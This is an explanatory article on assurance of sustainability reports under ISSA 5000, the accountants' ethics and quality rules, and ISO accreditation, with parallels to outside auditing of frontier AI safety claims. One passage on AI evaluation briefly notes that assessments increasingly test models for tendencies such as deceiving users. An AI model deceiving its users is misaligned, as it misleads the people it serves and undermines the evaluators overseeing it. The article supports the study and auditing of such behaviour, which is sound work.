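# Who may assure sustainability reports and AI safety claims: accountants, accredited bodies and technical evaluators

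## What is assurance, and why does it matter who gives it?

Assurance is an independent party's evidence-based conclusion, written for outside readers, on whether someone else's claim meets stated criteria. In a financial audit, the familiar example, a company's managers prepare the accounts, and an accounting firm examines them and publishes an opinion that investors and lenders can use without checking the ledgers themselves. Companies now also report on their emissions, labour practices and other sustainability matters, and a growing number of countries require them to hire an outside firm to assure at least part of these reports. That work often requires engineering or environmental science as much as accounting, so consultancies and certification companies compete with audit firms for it.

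The question of who may do the checking now also arises in artificial intelligence (AI). The companies that train the most capable models, usually called frontier developers, publish safety claims, which are statements about a model's dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, or how the company followed its own safety rules. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders cannot judge such claims from public information alone, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want private auditors, under public oversight, to see the confidential material and publish their conclusions.

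### The parts of an engagement

Suppose a haulage company states in its annual report that its lorries emitted 2,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide last year, and that the electricity it bought accounted for another 4,000. Emissions from a company's own fuel are called Scope 1, and those from purchased electricity Scope 2. The company calculated both figures from its bills instead of measuring the emissions directly. It multiplied the million litres of diesel on its invoices by about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide per litre, and the 10,000 megawatt-hours on its electricity bills by 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the average for the local grid.

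*The five elements*, a guide from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, says an assurance engagement has three separate parties. If the haulage company hires a firm to assure these figures, the company is the responsible party, which makes the claim and answers for it. The firm is the assurance provider, or "practitioner" in the accountants' standards. The readers are the third party, and at least one of them must be someone other than the company. A check that managers commission purely for their own use does not count as assurance under this definition, however careful it is.

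ISSA 5000, the first international standard for sustainability assurance, defines the other parts. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose audit standards are used in more than 130 jurisdictions, issued it in November 2024. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) reproduces the text. The standard covers only engagements in which the provider examines something that someone else has measured, such as the 2,700 tonnes.

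Criteria are the benchmarks for the measurement. The 4,000 tonnes for electricity, for example, come from the "location-based" method, which uses the average emissions of the local grid. If the company has contracts for renewable power, the "market-based" method may give a figure close to zero for the same electricity. Both methods are in normal use, so the provider cannot judge whether either figure is right until the criteria specify which method applies. Criteria can come from a law or a published framework, or the company can write its own. Under ISSA 5000, the provider has to judge whether they are suitable. It may presume that they are, absent signs to the contrary, when they come from the law or from a recognised body that follows a transparent process.

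The provider then gathers evidence, which must be enough in quantity ("sufficient", in the standard's wording) and good enough in quality ("appropriate"). It might trace a sample of invoices to actual deliveries, redo the multiplication, check that the emission factor fits the fuel, and check whether any depot is missing from the total. A missing depot is a misstatement, as is an arithmetic error. Misstatements undermine the claim only if they are material, meaning that one could reasonably expect them to influence the decisions of people who rely on the figures.

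The written conclusion comes last and need not be favourable. A provider can qualify its conclusion, reach an adverse one, or disclaim, meaning it declines to conclude because it could not get the evidence it needed.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Providers usually work at one of two levels of confidence, limited or reasonable, and the wording of the conclusion shows which. In the model texts of the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), a limited assurance conclusion states that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that" the information departs from the criteria in any material respect. A reasonable assurance conclusion opens with "In our opinion" and states positively that the information meets them. Limited assurance involves less work. For limited assurance on the diesel figure, a provider might compare fuel with mileage, redo the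 sum and question the staff who compiled it; for reasonable assurance it would probably also test invoices and the controls over how depots report. ISSA 5000 attaches no percentage to either level. It requires limited assurance to raise readers' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential" and leaves the rest to professional judgement. One engagement can give reasonable assurance on some disclosures and limited assurance on others. Neither level is a guarantee, and the model reports for both warn that fraud is harder to detect than error, since it may involve forgery or collusion. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" in financial auditing between what the public believes an audit rules out and what auditors undertake to find.

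### What the reader takes on trust

Readers of an assurance report don't see the invoices, the working papers or any arguments with management behind it. In its *CEP FY2019 Assurance Statement*, for example, the environmental consultancy Apex concluded that Apple's figures for energy, water, waste, paper and greenhouse gas emissions were "materially correct". Apex added that it had a code of ethics, and that no member of its team had a business relationship with Apple beyond what the assignment required. A year later, in its *Independent Assurance Statement* on other Apple data, Apex named Apple's stakeholders as the intended users and said that Apple's management was solely responsible for the information. Those stakeholders could not redo the work, so they had to decide whether to trust Apex. The published statement helps only a little with that decision, because the firm is vouching for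 itself.

What they would want to know comes down to competence, independence and quality management.

Whether an assurance provider would notice a mistake depends on its competence. ISSA 5000 separates skill in assurance (planning, gathering and weighing evidence, and reporting on it) from competence in the sustainability matter itself, and the person who leads an engagement needs both. An accountant may know how to sample ten thousand invoices but miss that the emission factor belongs to a different fuel blend, while an engineer may spot that error but draw the sample badly.

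Whether the provider would report the mistake after noticing it depends on its independence. The pressure is obvious when the company being examined pays the provider. *Conformity assessment* (2019), a standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, lists self-interest as a threat to impartiality, along with two less obvious threats: self-review, where people check their own work, and familiarity, where they trust the client instead of relying on evidence. If the provider had built the haulage company's emissions spreadsheet, it would face the threat of self-review. ISO and IEC count such help as consultancy, but not general training that offers the client no specific solutions.

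Quality management concerns the firm rather than the individual. It covers which clients the firm accepts, whether it gives a team enough time and the right people, and whether somebody outside the team reviews the difficult judgements before the report is issued. Relying on a gifted engagement leader in a badly run firm is risky, because the quality of the work may vary and the reader can't tell when it is poor.

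Formal qualifications alone do not make assurance reliable. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what happens when auditors draw most of their revenue from a few large clients. However much fees mattered in those two cases, the auditors, Arthur Andersen and EY, were among the largest and best-credentialed accounting firms in the world.

### Two traditions

Two professional worlds have grown up to supply these properties, largely apart from each other.

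The accounting profession starts by qualifying individuals, who pass professional exams, complete a period of supervised practice and join an institute that can discipline or expel them. Accountants follow a code from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which includes detailed rules on independence. Their firms apply ISQM 1, the IAASB's standard on how a firm must manage the quality of its audit and assurance work. A public regulator can also inspect the firms' files. In the US, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Such inspections developed for financial audits, and whether they cover a firm's sustainability work depends on the country. The ethics and quality rules also apply to sustainability work, and IAASB and IESBA (2025) present ISSA 5000, the ethics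 code and ISQM 1 as a single package.

The conformity-assessment tradition is that of certifiers, verifiers, inspection bodies and testing laboratories, the organisations behind safety marks on appliances and certificates for factories. Its rules come from ISO standards and apply to an organisation doing a particular kind of work. The general standard for checking claims is ISO/IEC 17029, published in 2019. It defines verification as confirming that a claim about the past is true, and validation as confirming that a claim about the future is plausible. A verifier would therefore check last year's 2,700 tonnes, and a validator would check the company's forecast of halving that figure by 2035. Narrower standards add requirements for particular fields. ISO 14065, for instance, covers bodies that handle environmental information, and ISO 14066 covers the competence of their teams.

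Accreditation provides an outside check that a body meets an ISO standard. It is a formal finding by a recognised national body that a certifier, verifier or laboratory is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. The United Kingdom's accreditor is UKAS. In the United States, ANAB accredits emissions verifiers. It reviews the applicant's documents, watches the applicant carry out a job (a "witness assessment"), visits its office and has it correct any problems. A committee then decides, and surveillance visits follow. Nobody sits an exam, but under IAF (2024), a document of the International Accreditation Forum, an emissions verifier must show how it evaluated its own staff, and the people who did the evaluating must themselves be competent.

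Accreditors also check one another through regular peer evaluation. Those that pass recognise one another's work, so a verifier accredited in one member country can expect to be accepted in the others. According to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*, the Forum and its counterpart for laboratories merged on 1 January 2026 into one organisation that brings together accreditation bodies and stakeholders from 142 countries under a single recognition arrangement.

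The two traditions have more in common than their vocabularies suggest. Both use limited and reasonable levels of assurance, and both require the checker to start from scepticism. ISO 14064-3, the method standard for emissions verifiers, grew out of an accountants' standard, ISAE 3000, which IAF calls its "seed document". One difference is that a body can work to ISO/IEC 17029 as an internal department of the company whose claim it checks, so readers cannot conclude from a mention of the standard alone that the verifier was external.

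### Evaluation is a different activity

Most outside scrutiny of AI models so far belongs to neither tradition. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. They distinguish it from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and from an audit, which uses either or both to provide assurance. An evaluation lab might set a model a hundred hacking tasks and find that it completes thirty. The lab has then produced a new measurement, and it may well stop there, without giving a formal opinion on anything the developer has claimed. Its counterpart in the haulage example is the technician who holds a sensor to the exhaust pipe.

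ISO/IEC make the same distinction between testing, which results in a characterisation, and verification, which results in a confirmation. Emissions verifiers also have a recognised way to report results without an opinion, called agreed-upon procedures. The verifier carries out steps agreed with the client beforehand and reports the facts it finds. Under the IAF rules, the wording must neither state nor imply assurance. AI evaluation produces a similar kind of output, although evaluators often design the tests themselves.

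A measurement may not be enough to support a conclusion about safety. A developer may claim that its product, as customers use it, will not help anyone mount a serious cyberattack. To reach that conclusion from a score of thirty tasks out of a hundred, somebody has to establish that the tested version is the one on sale, that the safeguards were switched on, and that thirty is acceptable under a stated criterion. Brundage and colleagues found that third-party assessments at the end of 2025 focused on what models can do and, increasingly, on tendencies such as deceiving users, and much less on how the companies govern risk.

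An audit firm could be expert in drawing conclusions from evidence but have little evidence to work with. A carbon verifier can check existing invoices and meter readings, but much of the evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities doesn't exist until someone skilled runs the tests. An assurance engagement on an AI safety claim may therefore need to include technical evaluation, much as ISO/IEC allow laboratory results to be used as an input to verification.

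AI researchers use "audit" and "assurance" inconsistently, which makes it harder to tell what a developer has bought. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for an examination of the technology and "assurance" for an examination of both the technology and the process behind it. It favours "assurance" partly because the word sounds more voluntary and more focused on improvement. Accountants would not recognise this usage, because for them the essential part of assurance is a conclusion that outsiders can rely on.

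The IAASB describes its standard for assuring sustainability reports as "profession agnostic" in *Sustainability Assurance ISSA 5000*. Anyone with the necessary competence may use it, provided they follow the accountants' ethics and quality rules or others at least as demanding. ISO/IEC list artificial intelligence among the possible new subjects for verification bodies. In both fields, the choice is whether the right to give assurance should depend on belonging to a profession or on meeting conditions open to any firm.

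## How does ISSA 5000 let a firm outside the accounting profession give assurance?

A certification company or an engineering consultancy can use ISSA 5000 without employing any accountants. If it does not follow the accounting profession's ethics and quality rules, a suitable authority must have found that the rules it does follow are at least as demanding. The IAASB considered letting firms make that judgment themselves, but dropped the idea before it finished the standard.

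### Why the IAASB wrote an open standard

IAASB and IESBA's *ISSA 5000 and IESSA* names three bodies that had called for profession-agnostic standards: the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), to which national securities regulators belong; the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system for the G20 governments; and the Public Interest Oversight Board, which oversees the work of the IAASB and IESBA. When the IAASB approved the project in September 2022, one stated aim was a standard that all assurance practitioners could implement. The IAASB published a draft on 2 August 2023 and took comments until 1 December. It received 143 responses, according to its *Basis for Conclusions* (2024), in which the board's staff explain its decisions.

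Some accountants thought the draft was too open because it allowed ethics and quality rules "at least as demanding" as their own. The accounting network Baker Tilly, in its *Response to request for comments* (2023), called that phrase problematic because it let others decide what it meant in practice. Baker Tilly wanted the IAASB to require everyone to follow the accountants' rules. Accreditors, by contrast, worried that the draft took too little account of their system. IAF (2023) complained that the draft contained nothing on how to manage competence or on the requirements that ISO/IEC 17029 sets for verification programmes.

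The IAASB declined to require every firm to follow the accountants' rules, the IESBA code and ISQM 1. That would have defeated the purpose of an open standard and held engineers to more than some countries require of auditors, since not every country applies those rules to all auditors of financial statements. Instead, the board changed the test for whether other rules are demanding enough. The requirement in the draft did not specify who would judge this, but under the final text an "appropriate authority" must have done so. The IAASB says it removed the option for firms to decide for themselves because it doubted they would apply the test consistently. It also reworded guidance that had seemed to demand a counterpart for every requirement in the accountants' rules. Under the final text, the other rules must cover the same matters and achieve the same aims.

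The draft would also have kept an older standard, ISAE 3410, for providers giving a separate conclusion on a greenhouse gas statement. Respondents found the boundary between the two standards confusing, and the final ISSA 5000 covers all sustainability information, including emissions. The IAASB therefore planned to withdraw ISAE 3410 once ISSA 5000 takes effect. The more general ISAE 3000, which accountants have also used for sustainability reports, remains in force for other subjects. An accountant assuring an AI developer's safety claim under the IAASB's standards would probably use ISAE 3000.

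All 18 members of the IAASB voted for the final text. The oversight board, PIOB (2024), certified it after following its whole development, and IOSCO (2024) congratulated the IAASB on finishing it. The standard applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026 and to information stated as at a specific date on or after that day, though providers may use it earlier. Under the international timetable, the first calendar-year report it covers is the one for 2027.

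### The conditions for entry

The conditions take up a small part of the standard, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants reproduces in full. A provider may claim to have followed ISSA 5000 only if it meets every requirement relevant to the job (paragraph 20). Paragraph 23 allows departures in exceptional circumstances, but the IAASB expects them only where a specific procedure would not achieve its purpose on a particular job, so this would hardly excuse a firm from the conditions on ethics or quality.

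Paragraph 34 requires the provider to comply with the parts of the IESBA code of ethics that concern sustainability assurance, known as IESSA, or with professional or legal rules that "an appropriate authority has determined to be at least as demanding as" those parts. Under paragraph A62, these other rules must cover all the matters the standard lists, including fees, loans, family relationships, long association with a client and the sale of other services to it, and must impose obligations that achieve the aims of the code's requirements.

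Paragraph 30 applies the same test to quality management. The engagement leader must belong to a firm that applies ISQM 1, or rules that an appropriate authority has found at least as demanding. "Firm" includes sole practitioners and corporations, and the person with power to bind the firm need not be called a partner.

An appropriate authority could be a national standard setter, a regulator, an oversight body, or a designated accreditation organisation that a public authority recognises (paragraphs A63 and A74). For certifiers and verifiers, this means that a body from their own tradition could make the finding. But the IAASB does not appoint these authorities, and the standard does not list equivalent rules. If no authority has made a finding about the rules a firm follows, the firm must adopt the accountants' rules. Short descriptions of the standard tend to leave out the authority's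 role. The IAASB fact sheet on ISSA 5000 and paragraph 6 of the standard, which sets out its premises, both mention rules "at least as demanding" but not the authority. The binding requirements in paragraphs 30 and 34 both include it.

By contrast, the firm judges its own competence. The engagement leader must have assurance skills gained through "extensive training and practical application", and enough sustainability competence to accept responsibility for the conclusions (paragraph 33). The leader must also understand the ethics rules that apply. The IAASB prescribes no examination, membership or number of years of experience. A leader with enough sustainability competence can put sensible questions to an expert, judge whether the answers are reasonable, and fit the expert's work into the rest of the engagement (paragraph A82). How much is enough is a matter of professional judgement.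 The leader must also determine that the team, together with any outside experts, has the right mix of skills and sufficient time (paragraph 42).

An authority judges the alternative rulebook, but the firm itself judges its own people, its independence from a particular client, and whether it should accept the job.

Under paragraph 26, the firm may take the job only if it has no reason to think it will fall short of the ethics rules, has determined that its people are competent and have enough time, and has agreed the terms with the client. It must also confirm that the preconditions in paragraphs 76 to 80 are met. Management must have a reasonable basis for what it reports, and the matters reported must be capable of consistent measurement. The criteria must be suitable and available to readers. The firm must expect to obtain the evidence it needs, and the engagement must have a "rational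 purpose", which rules out, for instance, a scope so selective that it misleads.

Two further rules protect the provider from a client who wants only the appearance of assurance. If the client restricts the work so severely that the provider expects to be unable to reach a conclusion, the provider must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it to (paragraph 27). A provider that has agreed to give reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance without a reasonable justification (paragraph 87).

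### Who directs the experts, and who answers for them

Few firms employ specialists in carbon accounting, biodiversity, factory safety and labour law, so ISSA 5000's provisions on using outside expertise matter to both accountants and non-accountants. The provider's duties depend on who does the work and how far the engagement leader can supervise it.

| Who does the work | Who directs it | What the provider must do |
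|---|---|---|
| An expert on the provider's own staff | The engagement leader, as for the rest of the team | Assess the expert's competence and objectivity, and whether the findings are adequate |
| An outside expert | The expert, within a scope agreed with the provider | Make the same assessments, and ask about interests or relationships that threaten objectivity |
| Another firm that the leader can supervise (a "component practitioner") | The engagement leader | Treat the firm's people as part of the team and take responsibility for reviewing their work |
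| Another firm that the leader cannot supervise ("another practitioner") | That firm | Assess its competence, the scope of its work and the adequacy of its evidence, and read more of its files if necessary |

Under ISSA 5000, an expert is someone whose expertise lies outside assurance, such as a hydrologist. To use the hydrologist's findings, the provider must understand the field well enough to set the scope of the work. It must then consider whether the findings are reasonable and agree with the other evidence, whether the assumptions and methods make sense, and whether important source data are accurate and complete (paragraphs 56 and 57). If the work falls short, the provider must agree on more work with the expert or carry out additional procedures itself. The IAASB staff regard it as implicit that a provider may not rely on an outside expert who turns out to be incompetent or biased,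 although no paragraph states this explicitly.

The leader may be unable to supervise another firm because that firm has already finished its work, because the law restricts access to its files, or because it works for a supplier that has no obligations to the reporting company. The provider can still use the firm's work, but must first determine what kind of work it is. Under paragraph A126, a verification may count as assurance if the verifier worked to recognised standards that allow it to gather enough evidence for a conclusion. A report that only gives findings, such as a laboratory's table of pollutants in waste water, is not assurance, but it may still serve as evidence. If the provider cannot get adequate evidence from the other firm or by any other means, it must qualify or disclaim its conclusion, or withdraw from the engagement.

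The engagement leader keeps overall responsibility for the engagement, whoever else contributes. The provider has "sole responsibility" for the conclusion, and using an expert does not reduce it (paragraph A136). If the provider mentions an expert's work in its published report, it must not name the expert unless the law requires it, or suggest that the expert shares responsibility for the conclusion (paragraph 192). This is a sensible way to stop a firm from using a famous expert's name to deflect responsibility, but readers may never learn who did the most technical part of the work.

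The IAASB has since revised its other standards on experts to fit new ethics rules from IESBA, but it did not change ISSA 5000. IAASB (2026) explains that the two boards had already agreed that their texts on experts worked together, and that a new standard in a changing field needed a period of stability.

### What the provider must tell readers about its rules

The provider must state in its report that it conducted the engagement in accordance with ISSA 5000 and which ethics and quality rules it followed. If these are the IESBA code and ISQM 1, naming them is enough. If not, the provider must identify the rules it used and name the authority that found them at least as demanding, separately for ethics and for quality (paragraph 190(d)). This is stricter than the 2023 draft, which would have let a provider disclose only the country its ethics rules came from. Readers can now ask the named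 authority whether it made such a finding.

The assurance report does not have to give the authority's reasons or state the provider's profession. For a listed company, it must name the engagement leader, unless doing so would create a significant threat to that person's security, but it does not have to describe the leader's qualifications.

### An engineering firm is asked to assure a full report

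Suppose the haulage company now publishes a full sustainability report. Besides emissions, it covers road accidents, drivers' hours and pay, labour conditions at suppliers, and the board's oversight of all this. The company asks an engineering firm for limited assurance on the whole report under ISSA 5000. The firm has verified greenhouse gas statements for years and is accredited under ISO 14065 for that work.

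The firm's accreditation is not enough by itself. The accreditor has found that the firm meets ISO 14065, but not that the ethics and quality rules the firm follows are at least as demanding as the IESBA code and ISQM 1. If a recognised accreditor or regulator has made that second finding, the firm meets both conditions with the rules it already has, and names the authority in its report. Otherwise, the firm must add the missing rules by adopting the sustainability provisions of the IESBA code and applying ISQM 1. It can do this without becoming an accounting firm, because the IAASB amended the definition of a firm in ISQM 1 to include practitioners who are not accountants. The change may still be large, since ISQM 1 covers matters ranging from the firm's leadership to how it monitors its own failings.

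The firm must then apply the rules to this client. Suppose a colleague in another department helped the haulage company design the system that records its fuel use. This creates a self-review threat, which the firm may be able to remove or reduce with safeguards if its ethics rules permit that. Otherwise it must decline the engagement, even if its engineers are highly skilled.

The firm's lead verifier probably has the assurance skills she needs, because she has planned verifications, drawn samples and written conclusions for years, and the IAASB accepts that verification can be a form of assurance. She will have to learn ISSA 5000, since paragraph 21 requires an understanding of the entire text, including the explanatory material. She clearly has the technical competence for emissions, but it isn't clear whether she has it for pay and labour conditions. The accreditation is no evidence either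 way, because it covers only greenhouse gas statements.

So the firm must add people. It could hire a specialist in labour rights as an outside expert, after checking that he has no ties to the haulage company, or bring in staff from a social-audit firm to work under the lead verifier's direction as part of her team. If an audit firm has already assured the wage figures of a foreign subsidiary, she can consider that work too, even though she did not supervise it. The lead verifier must still understand labour matters well enough to question the specialist and notice a poor answer. If she can't do that for half of the report, the firm needs another engagement leader or a narrower engagement.

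An engagement may cover only part of a report (paragraph 5), so the firm could offer assurance on emissions alone, provided that such a narrow scope is appropriate and does not mislead readers. This would solve the problem of competence, but the firm would still have to meet the same conditions on ethics and quality, which apply whatever the scope.

Some parts of the report may not be fit for assurance by anyone. Suppose the haulage company publishes a "driver wellbeing score" calculated with a secret formula it bought from a consultant. Readers could not see the criteria, so the engineering firm must persuade the company to disclose them or leave the score out of the engagement. Or suppose the company refuses to show payroll records for the depots where most of its drivers work. If the firm expects that it could not reach a conclusion about the information it was asked to assure without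 those records, it must decline the engagement. An audit firm would have to do the same in both cases.

If the engineering firm has no recognised equivalent rules and does not want to adopt the accountants' rules, it must decline any engagement under ISSA 5000. It can still verify the emissions under ISO 14064-3 where the law allows it and the client agrees. Its statement could be just as accurate, but it could not refer to ISSA 5000.

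### What only national law can do

A firm that meets all these conditions may still not be allowed to do the work. According to the IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), each jurisdiction decides whether assurance is compulsory, whether to require ISSA 5000 or add to it, and who may carry out engagements. A country can exclude the engineering firm by reserving the work for statutory auditors. It can also admit the firm under its own standard, but following the local rules does not automatically amount to compliance with ISSA 5000, according to the IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025).

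A jurisdiction can also adopt ISSA 5000 without requiring every assurance firm to use it. In September 2026, the IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* listed 24 jurisdictions that had adopted the standard or a local equivalent. In Japan, for example, the requirement to use it in voluntary work applies to members of the accountants' institute, so an engineering firm there can use other standards for such work.

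Much of what makes a financial auditor answerable to the public lies outside any assurance standard. ISSA 5000 requires the provider to keep a file that would let an experienced outsider reconstruct the work (paragraph 69), but the IAASB has no power to inspect that file. Only an inspector with a right of access, such as an audit regulator or, for an accredited firm, its accreditor, can do so. The client agrees in the terms of the engagement to give access to its records and staff. If the client breaks this promise, the provider can qualify its conclusion or withdraw, but only a law could give it the right to demand the documents. ISSA 5000 does not itself require a provider that discovers fraud to tell an outside authority, but the provider must find out whether the law or its ethics rules require it (paragraph 67).

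A firm that falsely claims to have followed ISSA 5000 breaches paragraph 20 of the standard, but the IAASB cannot fine it or ban it from further work. A regulator, court or professional institute might do so, and an accreditor could withdraw the firm's accreditation.

The lack of inspection is a problem even for firms that choose the accountants' rules. Paragraph 30 requires an authority's finding only about alternative rules, so a firm that declares that it applies ISQM 1 does not need anyone to confirm this. A regulator or an institute may already monitor an audit firm that makes this declaration, at least for its financial audits, but an engineering firm might have nobody checking it unless national law puts it under a supervisor or its accreditor agrees to check.

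## When are another profession's rules "at least as demanding"?

A verifier that wants to use ISSA 5000 under its own rules needs an authority to compare those rules with IESSA on ethics and ISQM 1 on quality management. As written, the ISO rules that accredited verifiers follow are less strict on independence but stricter on technical competence and on review before a report is issued. Accreditation also includes outside inspection, which IESSA and ISQM 1 do not. Whether the ISO rules and accreditation together are "at least as demanding" depends largely on how the authority makes the comparison.

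### What IESSA requires

IESBA approved IESSA in December 2024, with 16 of the 17 members present in favour. IESBA's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), written by the board's staff, explains the premise that assurance on a public sustainability report should meet the same ethical standards as an audit of financial statements. IESBA therefore took the audit rules, changed the vocabulary where necessary, and even kept the paragraph numbering.

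The rules rest on five principles: integrity, objectivity, professional competence and due care, confidentiality, and professional behaviour, which includes obeying the law. The principles apply to every sustainability assurance engagement and to any other service the firm sells to the same client. The firm must look for threats to the principles and to its independence, and judge how serious each threat would seem to a reasonable and informed outsider. It must remove each threat or reduce it to an acceptable level. If it can't, it must give up the interest or service that causes the threat, or give up the engagement.

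The detailed independence rules apply more narrowly, when a company reports under a general-purpose framework and either the law requires the information or the company publishes it to help investors and others make decisions. The haulage company's full sustainability report would qualify, but a single emissions figure sent to a ministry probably would not. The strictest rules apply only to public interest entities, which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. IESBA takes this label from the financial audit, although some respondents objected that a company's financial condition is a poor guide to the public interest in its sustainability report.

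If the haulage company is listed, IESBA's *Summary of Prohibitions in the IESSA* (2025) lists many things that the engineering firm assuring its report may not do. The firm may not prepare the company's sustainability data or sell the company any other service that might lead the firm to check its own work, however small the effect on the report. It therefore could not design the fuel-recording system or advise on forecasts that appear in the report. Safeguards cannot make these services acceptable, though they sometimes could for an unlisted client. The client's board or audit committee must normally agree even to the services that are permitted.

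IESBA also limits how much a firm may depend on one client. If a public interest entity supplies more than 15% of the firm's total fees for five years running, the firm must resign after its fifth report, unless there is a compelling public-interest reason to stay. The assurance fee may not depend on the result. Team members and their immediate families may not own shares in the client.

Nobody may hold a key role on the engagement for more than seven years. According to IESBA's *Proportionality of the IESSA* (2025), the engagement leader must then stay off it for five years, the quality reviewer for three, and other key leaders for two.

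Lastly, the assurance provider must respond to breaches of law. If the engineering firm discovers that depot managers have falsified drivers' hours, it must raise the matter with the company's management or board and consider whether to take it further. IESBA had to decide whether the firm must also tell the company's financial auditor. Regulators mostly wanted an obligation, while other respondents feared leaks of confidential information. Under the final rule, a firm that also audits the company must tell its audit team, if the law allows, and any other firm need only consider telling the auditor. IESBA's staff concede that this distinction depends solely on whether the two practitioners belong to the same firm. An engineering firm never audits the accounts, so it need only consider telling the auditor.

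### What ISQM 1 requires

The IAASB issued ISQM 1 in December 2020 to replace an older standard on quality control. Under ISQM 1, a firm sets objectives for matters such as leadership, ethics, client acceptance and staffing, then identifies what could stop it from meeting them and designs a response to each risk. An engineering firm with only one specialist in biofuel emission factors might list her departure as a risk and train a second person. Resources under the standard include people, software, written methods and bought-in services.

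An engagement quality reviewer from outside the team may examine the team's main judgements before the report goes out. ISQM 1 requires this review for audits of listed companies, but for a sustainability engagement only if the law requires it or the firm decides that the risks justify it. The firm also inspects a selection of finished engagements, looks for the causes of any failings and corrects them. At least once a year, the person with ultimate responsibility for the firm's quality management system must conclude whether it works.

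### The rules for accredited verifiers

Most of the ISO rules that correspond to IESSA and ISQM 1 are in ISO/IEC 17029 and ISO 14065. ISO 14064-3, the method standard, corresponds most closely to ISSA 5000. A newer standard, ISO 14019-4, applies ISO/IEC 17029 to environmental, social and governance information. ISO published it in February 2026 as part of its *Sustainability information* series.

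ISO's final draft of *Sustainability information* (2025) sets some requirements of its own for verification bodies. A body must have a mechanism, independent of its operations, to ensure its impartiality, and it may not tie its payment to a favourable opinion. It must specify the competence that each verification programme and sustainability topic requires, and periodically monitor how its people perform. Accreditors have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, under which they reassess a body at least every five years and normally visit it at least every two.

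The comparison below uses the strictest version of IESSA, which applies to public interest entities. The last column compares the wording of the rules and is not an authority's finding.

| Matter | Accountants' rules (IESSA, ISQM 1) | Accredited verifiers' rules (ISO) | ISO rule is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Integrity, objectivity, competence and due care, confidentiality, professional behaviour | Impartiality, integrity, competence, confidentiality and due care, among others | Roughly equal |
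| Other services to the client | None that might create a self-review threat | No consultancy on the claim that the body verifies | Weaker |
| Dependence on one client | Resign after five years above 15% of fees | Manage the threat; no fixed limit | Weaker |
| Payment by result | Banned for the assurance, restricted for other services | No payment tied to a favourable opinion | Equal for the assurance, narrower otherwise |
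| Long service | Seven years at most, then two to five years away | Treat familiarity as a threat; no fixed term | Weaker |
| Breaches of law by the client | Staged duty to raise the matter, consider further action and consider telling the auditor | Tell the appropriate parties (ISO 14064-3) | Weaker |
| Risk assessment by the firm | Quality objectives, risks and a response to each | Management system that addresses risks, with separate control of risks to impartiality | Of a different kind |
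| People and competence | Enough competent people, tools and methods | Competence specified by programme and topic, with periodic monitoring | Stronger on technical competence |
| Review before the report | By an outsider to the team, where law or risk requires it | By an outsider to the team, every time | Stronger in reach |
| Monitoring and repair | Inspection of finished work, search for causes, yearly evaluation | Internal audit, management review, corrective action | Roughly equal |
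| Outside inspection | None in the standards themselves; depends on national law | Assessment and surveillance by the accreditor | Stronger |

The ISO rules are weakest where IESSA sets numerical limits. ISO/IEC 17029 covers the same threats as the accountants' rules, but it lets the verifier decide how to handle them. If a firm has worked for one client for twelve years, an accreditor can ask how it has handled the threats this creates, but can't cite a limit that the firm has broken. Particular schemes often add such limits. California's greenhouse gas reporting rules, for example, stop a company from using the same verification firm for more than six years in a row. This is stricter than IESSA, which requires individuals to rotate but lets the firm stay.

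On competence, however, the final draft of ISO 14019-4 is more detailed than ISQM 1. About a third of the draft is an annex of competence requirements. ISQM 1, which applies to firms that audit accounts as well as to those that assure emissions, leaves each firm to work out what its people need to know.

### Matching clauses or matching aims

The final text of ISSA 5000, as the IAASB's staff explain it, requires only that the other profession's rules cover the same matters and have the same aims as IESSA. An authority that instead compared the ISO rules with IESSA clause by clause would have to reject them, because they have no 15% limit and no seven-year limit.

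This helps the verifiers, though perhaps less than it seems to. Rotation is meant to stop a leader from growing too close to a client. One authority might accept that a documented assessment of familiarity, which an accreditor reviews every couple of years, achieves this. Another could reasonably answer that people are bad judges of their own familiarity, which is why the accountants' code has a fixed limit. The wording supports either view, so a verifier using the same rulebook could pass in one country and fail in another.

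The test also leaves little room for trade-offs. The other rules have to cover every matter, so a verifier can't make up for a missing limit on fees by pointing to its compulsory reviews. An authority that asked which system as a whole produces more trustworthy reports would not be applying the test in ISSA 5000.

A verifier can close the gaps in its independence rules while still following ISO standards. Under ISO's final draft, a verification programme or an applicable code of ethics may add specific independence rules, which then bind the verification body. A programme's owner could therefore add a fee limit, a rotation period and a longer list of banned services, and accreditors could check them on their usual visits. The combination of ISO procedures and the accountants' independence rules would very likely pass the "at least as demanding" test.

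### What accountants, regulators and certifiers want

Accountancy Europe, which represents European countries' accountancy institutes, believes the market should be open to providers under equivalent rules on assurance, ethics and quality, with public oversight. Blomme reports this position in *CSRD*, an article on the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, agrees. Fiona Murray, its head of EU public affairs, told Hinks, a journalist writing for ACCA's magazine, that other providers could increase competition but "must match auditors' education, training and ethical standards".

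Panos Prodromides, chair of the committee of EU audit regulators (CEAOB), wanted much the same when Hinks interviewed him. His list included training and examination, continuing education, quality assurance, ethics, independence and confidentiality. He also thought that independent providers could come to dominate if they were assessed as higher quality than auditors.

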